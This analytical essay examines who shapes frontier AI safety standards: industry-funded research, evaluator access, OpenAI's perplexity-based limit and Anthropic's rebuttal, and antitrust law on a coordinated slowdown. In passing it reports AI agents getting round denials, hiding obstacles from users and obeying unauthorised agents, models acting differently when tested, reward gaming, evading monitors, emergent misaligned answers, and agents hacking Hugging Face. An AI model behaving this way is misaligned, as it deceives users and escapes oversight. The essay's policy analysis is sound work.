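Universities can't easily fill the gap. To learn how a chatbot affects people in ordinary use, researchers need records of that use, which the companies hold. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to such data.

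How a company divides its computing power is another sign of its priorities. Infobae reports that Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing power to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. One week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Some safety research also needs many people but little computing power. No other figure of this kind is available for comparison, and it would help if rivals published theirs using the same definition.

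Companies could also influence what universities study. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from a decade later. They recorded, sentence by sentence, what each paper presented as valuable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, but only 15% connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. The share with a company-affiliated author rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods.

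But the companies may not have caused those priorities. Based on the percentages, roughly 60 of the 100 papers had no author from a company. Since only four papers in the whole sample did not mention performance, at least 56 of those 60 must have valued it too. Companies may have joined and later funded a field whose researchers already cared most about performance.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare large technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They searched the CVs of 135 computer scientists working on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58%) had received grants, fellowships or similar support from large technology companies. The true share among all 135 would be 36% if none of the other 52 had such funding, and 74% if all of them did. In a smaller group who worked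 on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had some financial tie to these companies, counting internships and joint appointments.

That is a lot of contact, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies give grants to prominent people, and an internship ten years ago may have no effect on what a professor writes now. A study of influence would have to compare similar researchers with and without company money, or the same researchers before and after they received it. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because cigarette makers funded research to cast doubt on a danger, while several AI companies publicly say their own products could be catastrophic.

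### Building the tests

A standard needs an existing test, and the first workable one often stays in use because researchers need to compare new results with earlier ones. Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster (2021) studied this habit in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* by tracking dataset use across machine learning. They found that twelve institutions had created the datasets behind more than half of all uses. These included universities such as Stanford as well as companies such as Google and Microsoft, so the few institutions that can shape a field's tests need not be businesses.

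Universities find it harder to supply tests of frontier models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes building a fixed set of tasks when the company notices a specific failure in one of its models. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 cover agents that get round explicit denials, hide obstacles from the user, delete or expose things they shouldn't, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The company also watches for the same failures during training and in real use.

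A developer's greatest advantage over outside groups is that it can compare tests with real use. A model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for and found, to its researchers' surprise, that they respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests had some value. An outside group could write equally good tests but couldn't make this comparison without the production records.

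Independent groups also have to test models whose capabilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the evaluator METR, say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. As models improve, tests need longer and harder tasks to tell them apart, and somebody has to pay skilled people to create and check those tasks. The developers can do this more easily than anyone else. A standards body that wants new tests every three months, as Demis Hassabis proposed, would need a large budget or would have to take many of its tests from the companies.

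### Deciding who may examine a model

How much an outsider can learn about a closed model depends on the kind of access its developer allows.

| Access | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| The product that customers use | How the model behaves with its safeguards on |
| A version without the usual safeguards | What an attacker could do after getting past them |
| The weights, or the raw model before later training | Whether extra training brings out hidden abilities, and how well the model predicts text |
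| Internal records and interviews with staff | How the company uses unreleased models and whether it follows its own rules |

Researchers sometimes struggle to get even the access that customers have. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) reviewed companies' terms of use and found that rules against misuse could also apply to people looking for flaws in good faith, who risked having their accounts suspended. More than 350 people signed an open letter asking companies to protect such research. The review establishes that companies had the power to suspend these researchers' accounts, but it doesn't measure how many studies never took place because of it.

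The companies have differed in how much access they give outside testers. In 2024 Google DeepMind let some of them turn its safety filters down or off, so that the results reflected what the model could do. A tester who has only a few days to get past the filters may miss something that users find after months of trying.

Deep access can come with limits on what an evaluator may publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on such evidence, so that readers could see which ones they had no way to check.

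The same difficulty arose with a more important study that November. Anthropic invited METR to interview researchers and examine internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as writing that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted".

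Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but both reasons justify the same redactions, so only someone who had seen the redacted passages could judge whether Anthropic removed more than safety required.

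### Supplying the experts

Government institutes need people who have worked on frontier models, and most of those people have worked for a developer. The UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind for senior posts. Its American counterpart appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety in 2024. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. (Companies also send staff to the committees that write European technical standards.)

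These careers are easy to document, but there is hardly any evidence of how they affect standards. Former employees may share their old employer's assumptions, for example that the worst risks come from very capable models and can be found by testing. They may also know the company's weaknesses and be harder to mislead. Christiano and Irving had both published work on the dangers of advanced AI before joining a government institute, so their interest in testing for those dangers predates that work. No study compares standards written by former company researchers with standards written by others on the same subject.

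There is stronger evidence of a shortage of candidates than of any bias. In 2025, the UK institute had about £66 million a year. Meta's reported contract with Matt Deitke would have used more than half of that each year.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

When a few companies hold most of the research capacity, they also have to supply the measures used to set joint limits, as a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how well they predict text. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes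 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", to be used alongside other evaluations.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The model's log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and lower is better.

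Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.83, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

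OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then below 0.8. With natural logarithms, that is a fall from about 2.7 effective options to fewer than 2.3. Pachocki associates this small numerical change with large gains in ability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that important results began to arrive one after another when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

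That uncertainty is Pachocki's main argument for the measure. A limit on perplexity would apply before anybody knew which abilities to look for, whereas a test for hacking will find only hacking. The limit would also work regardless of how much of the research AI did by itself. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show better monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

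He also listed four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after the first stage of training, including those from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

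The first problem in comparing models is that they divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the values of −ln p add up to 4.16. If another developer's model gave the same text the same overall probability but split it into three tokens instead of four, its average would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4. The second model would look much worse despite predicting the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Thezvi, mentions a concern that even OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

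### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued against basing a limit on this measure alone. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. This can make a model much more capable while barely changing its pretraining score, which Kaplan calls loss.

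Kaplan supported this with OpenAI's figures and an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the numbers.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
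| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Anthropic's models have the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Thezvi reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph before Kaplan replied, observing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

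This is a strong objection to a limit based only on perplexity, but OpenAI's proposal was somewhat broader. Pachocki wanted "perplexity and other measurements" and had already acknowledged the gap. OpenAI and Kaplan disagree about how much weight the score should have. OpenAI would build the standard around it, while Kaplan would start from what finished models can do.

Kaplan's second complaint was that developers could manipulate the score. On most tests they want their models to look better, but under this limit they would want them to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and ln 0 is minus infinity, so one Z in the text makes the perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor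 would notice that trick, but a smaller one might be enough. If a developer made its model assign far too low a probability to one token in every hundred, adding 10 to −ln p each time, the model's log-perplexity would rise by 0.1, for example from 0.7 to 0.8.

He also worried that a limit on pretraining would probably lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model trained on badly designed rewards may learn to raise its score in ways nobody intended. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell as the size of the pretrained model increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is only a correlation across four models that may differ in other ways. Kaplan acknowledged that models have also become better at recognising tests, which further complicates the comparison.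 He also conceded part of OpenAI's case, since models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down.

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would combine several measures, including a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the laboratories would verify the results.

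### Why outsiders can't settle the dispute

Checking OpenAI's curve would require the raw pretrained models and the text OpenAI tested them on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI doesn't sell access to the raw models, and that the text is a collection of the company's own code that it kept out of training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) states that third parties can't verify the figures.

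Anthropic's counter-evidence has the same defect. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the shapes of the two curves can be compared but not their heights. The index Kaplan relied on combines hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and *Epoch AI*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, notes that its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the public version. Outsiders can check one part of the argument by comparing released models on public tests, where o3 does better than GPT-4.5, but they have to rely on OpenAI for the loss figures.

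A limit would not affect all developers equally. A developer that relied on better pretraining would reach it sooner than one that relied on reinforcement learning, and might have to stop while the other continued. Without comparable scores, outsiders cannot work out which developer a particular limit would stop first, so they cannot tell whether a company supports a measure because it is good or because it suits the company. Publishing the curves did put both companies at some disadvantage, since competitors can see how they are progressing.

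Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for testing all the developers, which would deal with the comparison problem. Their other conditions are harder to meet. Competent auditors would have to read the training code and data for signs of manipulation, and perhaps train the model further to see whether its developer had hidden some of its ability. Someone would also have to rule on unclear cases, such as a company that stops training its models to predict the next token. Pachocki's essay doesn't name anyone to do this.

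They still favour the limit as a starting point that developers could improve, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. Their main reservation is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped anyone from using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole those methods, could then catch up with the old trend very quickly. An auditor who looked only at finished models wouldn't see this store of unused methods growing.

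### How far outsiders have reduced their dependence

There is a good case for letting developers do much of this work, because they know their systems best and can see failures in real use that a university would never encounter. Without Pachocki's and Kaplan's figures, there would have been nothing to argue about. But knowing how a model behaves doesn't qualify a company to decide how much risk other people should accept. A standards body can use a company's evidence without giving the company a vote on the threshold, as long as someone independent can check the evidence.

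The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to doing this on the public's behalf. With its American counterpart, it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in October and December 2024. By September 2025, OpenAI had also given the institute versions of its models without the usual refusals and details of safeguards that it hadn't made public. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In May 2024, it had released Inspect, free software for running tests, so other evaluators no longer have to build their own from scratch.

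These arrangements have reduced the companies' control over testing more than their control over access. The institute has its own specialists and can choose what to look for, but it examines models under voluntary agreements and can't order a developer to provide one. A company that disliked the institute's findings could give it less access next time.

Private evaluators have examined more of the companies' internal work. METR's November report dealt with the speed of Anthropic's research, which no test of a released product could have revealed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, then said publicly that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Her statement suggests that METR does not merely repeat what Anthropic wants. However, METR examined Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic decided what to redact.

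Evaluators embedded in the companies could make such work routine. Dario Amodei wants federal law to require these evaluators, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A law would most affect companies that have invited no evaluators. As of early December 2026, evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI still needed the companies' consent to work there, and the few organisations able to do the work couldn't have covered every developer in the same depth.

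Open-weight models give outsiders the most freedom. Anyone with enough hardware can retrain one, examine its internal activity and publish the results without permission. If the developer has also released the raw pretrained version, outsiders can calculate its perplexity on any text, which they can't do for GPT-6.2 or Claude.

Research on smaller or older models can influence the leading laboratories too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. They used a retraining service that OpenAI sells, but also found a weaker effect in an open model from Alibaba. Others then reproduced it in open models with only half a billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer. Within months, OpenAI published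 its own investigation of the question these outside researchers had raised.

Open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index in the first part of 2026. They are close enough for a lot of research on how models reason, fail and respond to training. They are less useful for studying whether a particular company's unreleased model is safe, or how millions of people are using its product. Outsiders also need some developer to publish the weights.

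## When joint standards shut out competitors, and what competition law allows

Large companies can afford the tests that a safety standard requires more easily than small ones can. A company can gain by raising its rivals' costs through a rule that burdens them more than itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this tactic in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983).

Competition lawyers had until then worried mainly about predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals close and then raises prices. This is risky because the company takes the losses first and its rivals may survive. A company that raises its rivals' costs can gain as soon as they sell less or charge more, even if they stay in business. Salop and Scheffman's examples include higher wages across the coal industry, which could benefit a mechanised mine because they would raise costs more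 for mines that employed more people.

Suppose a standard requires an audit costing $20 million per model, and each company releases one model a year. The audit costs 0.1% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $20 billion and 10% if it earns $200 million. If the smaller company cancels its model and its would-be customers bring the larger company $50 million in profit, the larger company gains $30 million after paying for its own audit. This can happen without the larger company intending it, and the audit may still be worth its price if it prevents a serious accident.

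Real evaluation budgets can be much bigger. The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which equals the smaller company's entire revenue in the example. Anthropic chose to spend the money, so the figure doesn't show what a standard would require. But a standard based on the leading developers' practices could cost far more than a start-up can afford.

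The usual remedy is to exempt companies below a certain revenue or models below a certain training cost, as some statutes already do. But if the exemption ends at $500 million in revenue, a company earning $499 million pays nothing, while one earning $501 million pays 4% of its revenue for the same audit. A shared fund that charged every developer 0.1% of revenue would remove this jump in cost.

Such a fund would not fix the other weakness of a revenue threshold, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company can build a risky model as training gets cheaper, or retrain someone else's open-weight model. Regulators could set the threshold by capability instead, but then a small company with a very capable model would need the full audit. Any threshold will therefore burden some small companies or miss some dangerous models.

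### Cohere's charge of a cartel

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made the best-known accusation of exclusion on 13 September 2026, when he called the leading American laboratories "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* The day before, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the industry to slow down together and the government to relax competition law to allow this. Gomez agreed that AI needs safeguards but objected to a few companies both writing them and deciding how fast the technology should advance.

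Gomez offered two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. It later recognised a few more, but by 2000 mergers had brought the number back to three. Those three went on to give top ratings to securities built from risky mortgages. In 1985 the European Commission exempted carmakers' dealer networks from some competition rules after the manufacturers argued that cars were too complex and dangerous for anyone to sell and repair without restriction.

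The rating agencies are the closer comparison, because a standards body that certifies auditors could create the same kind of closed list. The car exemption covered contracts between manufacturers and their dealers, which competition law treats more leniently than agreements between rivals.

Strictly speaking, "cartel" fits only half of Gomez's complaint. A cartel limits output or raises prices, which hurts customers but usually helps competitors outside it, because they can win the sales it gives up. If only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Cohere could catch up. But Cohere would suffer if their rules also applied to it, or if customers began to require a certificate it couldn't afford.

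Gomez has an interest in the outcome too. His company, Cohere, sells models that customers run on their own systems, and in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (Gomez, 2026) he urged governments not to depend on a few central providers. But Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he wanted the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry, which would not leave Cohere to write the rules.

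Open-weight developers have a different problem, because they couldn't comply with a standard that required them to monitor or withdraw a released model, even with a threshold or a subsidy. Cohere signed the July 2026 letter in support of open models, as did OpenAI and Google, two of the companies Gomez later criticised. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only one of the biggest AI companies not to sign.

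Excluding Chinese developers is partly the declared aim of Amodei's plan. He wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he supported limits on chip exports and on unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China Daily compared the arrangement to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. Amodei is open about this effect and about his reason, which is national security. But the same measures would also protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors.

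### What the laboratories reply

Anthropic has long faced such accusations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that the company's request for compulsory tests would bring new accusations of trying to lock in its dominance. In a post that The Code archived, Anthropic says its proposals slow the leaders and favour smaller challengers. It supported a California law that exempted companies below $500 million and objected to a lower threshold in an earlier bill. It also wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for less capable ones.

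Those are real concessions, because a company trying to exclude start-ups would prefer a low threshold. But the concessions help a company such as Cohere or Mistral less as it grows, and an equal slowdown would still preserve Anthropic's lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race as it prepared to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

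OpenAI defended cooperation as a way to reassure the public. Sam Altman told a conference that people get "very scared" when they suspect a company might not do the right thing, CNA reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared AI labs to airlines, which help each other on safety while competing for passengers.

Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubted that the companies could run a cartel even if they wanted to, because they are too competitive and Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join one. The economics support that view, since the others would keep losing customers to Meta if it stayed out of a slowdown. This argument is stronger against a lasting agreement on speed than against an exclusive standard, which the others could set without Meta.

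### Evidence that would separate exclusion from safety

Comparing the costs of possible requirements is a more useful check on a standard than its drafters' stated motives. If a $2 million test finds the same faults as a $20 million audit, and the drafters insist on the audit, safety doesn't explain their choice. If only the audit finds the faults, outsiders have a weaker complaint, although they could still ask for help paying for the audit.

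A standards body's admissions record would also help show whether it shuts out competitors. The body should publish its admission requirements, and after a few years some companies that didn't help found it should have qualified. Gomez's rating agencies would have done badly by both measures.

Once a rule is in force, researchers could compare companies just above its size threshold with companies just below it. If those above released fewer models but had just as many accidents, the rule would be excluding them without making anyone safer. The comparison would be rough, because there are few developers and serious accidents are rare. No such study exists yet, and most of the joint standards are too new or too vague to test. The evidence so far shows that exclusion is possible and that several companies would gain from it, but not that any joint AI standard has driven a competitor out.

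### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost every contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They consider several questions to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

1. Did the companies agree? Each may slow down alone, and rivals that behave alike have not necessarily agreed to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.
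2. Is it the kind of agreement courts always condemn? Rivals that fix prices, limit output or divide up customers normally break the law whatever their reasons.
3. If not, does it do more harm than good to competition? Under this "rule of reason", the plaintiff must show harm, and the company may answer with a benefit such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing a less restrictive way to get the same benefit.
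4. Is the restraint a necessary part of a legitimate project? Courts may allow it if so. Attorneys general from 11 states and Washington, DC, want a strict version of this test, under which it isn't enough that a restraint accompanies a lawful project, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

Company lawyers are nervous because of the penalties. The government can bring criminal charges in the worst cases, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If 30 million subscribers each lost $10 of value, the tripled damages would be $900 million, and the plaintiffs could demand all of it from any one of the companies.

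An agreement to limit competition is hard to defend on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because claiming that competition itself is harmful can't justify restraining it. Developers that defended an agreed slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would have to explain why their case is different. They could argue that unsafe AI harms people who never bought it, but collapsing bridges also harm people who had no part in buying them.

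Courts are more lenient toward standards, since a shared plug or test can make products better and easier to compare. They mainly ask whether the process was fair. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a proposal to allow plastic pipe for electrical wiring in a national safety code. Allied Tube and other makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, and some experts worried about toxic fumes from burning plastic. The Supreme Court still upheld the verdict against Allied Tube, because the company had an economic interest in the result and had packed the meeting with its supporters.

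*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a less visible abuse. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. The executive and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society, and the chairman then wrote the answer, which implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The market leader's sales staff showed the answer to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society had neither ordered the scheme nor gained from it.

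An AI standards body would face the same danger if developers' employees decided which outside tests or auditors met its rules. It could reduce the danger by keeping employees out of decisions about their employers' competitors.

American competition law lets companies jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would ruin a competitor, because the Constitution protects the right to petition. Part of this doctrine comes from *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the coal-industry case behind Salop and Scheffman's example. So Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully lobby Congress to require an audit that start-ups couldn't afford, but they could break the law by imposing a similar audit privately.

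### What European law allows

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The article exempts an agreement that improves products or technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is necessary, and some competition remains. This exemption gives AI developers more room than American law does to argue that a restriction makes products safer.

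Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, a technical standard normally complies with competition law if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have trouble meeting the open-participation condition if only its three founders wrote the rules.

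The guidelines also added a lenient path for sustainability standards, which cover aims such as cutting pollution or protecting human rights. To qualify, companies must stay free to do better than the standard and may not exchange more sensitive information than they need. Either their combined market share must also be no more than 20%, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The frontier developers' combined share would probably exceed 20%. It is unclear whether preventing an AI catastrophe counts as sustainability, although preventing some harms to human rights might.

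### From shared warnings to a shared slowdown

The legal risk of a joint safety measure depends mostly on how much it limits what customers can buy and when.

| What the companies agree to do | Legal risk | Reason | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about vulnerabilities and attacks | Low | Improves products without limiting competition | Leaving out prices, customers and release plans |
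| Use common tests | Low to moderate | Makes models easier to compare, but could exclude a rival | Open drafting; each company decides what to do with its results |
| Delay releases for an agreed period | High | Customers get new products later | Tying the wait to a specific safety check that each company completes separately |
| Slow development to an agreed rate | Highest | Limits output and innovation directly | A law that sets the limit, or an exemption |

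In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved the kind of exchange in the top row for ordinary hacking, stating that companies could share technical details of cyberattacks and defences. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing flaws in AI systems, but not for agreements on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. Even an exchange of warnings needs limits. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began working together in 2026 to prevent copying of their models, Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called AI collaboration "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

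A European case shows how a technical discussion can turn into a cartel. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel on one filling. They could have built cars that cleaned their exhaust better than the law required, but assured each other they wouldn't compete on this. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

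The carmakers' case was the first in which the Commission punished a cartel that restricted only technical development, so AI companies can't assume they are safe just because they never discuss prices. But the Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank and common quality standards for the fluid. A common format for testing AI models resembles this acceptable cooperation, while a joint promise to do no more for safety than the law requires would resemble the conduct the Commission punished.

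The carmakers had agreed to make their cars less clean, whereas an AI slowdown is meant to make products safer. An American example suggests that this difference may not prevent an investigation. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it in early 2020 without taking action, but a cautious lawyer would still consider the risk of spending months under investigation.

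Rivals can also break the law by agreeing not to compete for staff. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled and promised to stop, without paying a fine. Their engineers then sued for lost wages. In 2015 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel settled that suit for $415 million, after a judge had rejected $324.5 million as too little.

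That case matters for AI safety because rival laboratories might want a no-hire promise when their researchers work together on tests, and the promise would need to be narrow and necessary for the project. The case also shows that an easy settlement with the government doesn't protect a company from private lawsuits.

### The slowdown call and the waiver

Amodei's proposal of 12 September 2026 falls in the riskiest row of the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

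His plan had three steps. Anthropic would immediately let independent evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, governments would try to include authoritarian countries. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

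Altman supported a slower pace but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). Three days later, Lehane said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic may not disagree about the law, because Amodei wanted both security talks, which are probably already legal, and a joint limit on the pace of development, which probably isn't.

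Current and former American antitrust officials were skeptical of the request. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His predecessor Lina Khan, who seldom agrees with this administration, also rejected special treatment for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

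The Justice Department was a little more welcoming. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust work, said the department was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance. He was willing to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, but none had asked, according to Nylen (2026), in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go considerably further than a narrow waiver for conversations, and President Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

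### The subscribers' lawsuit

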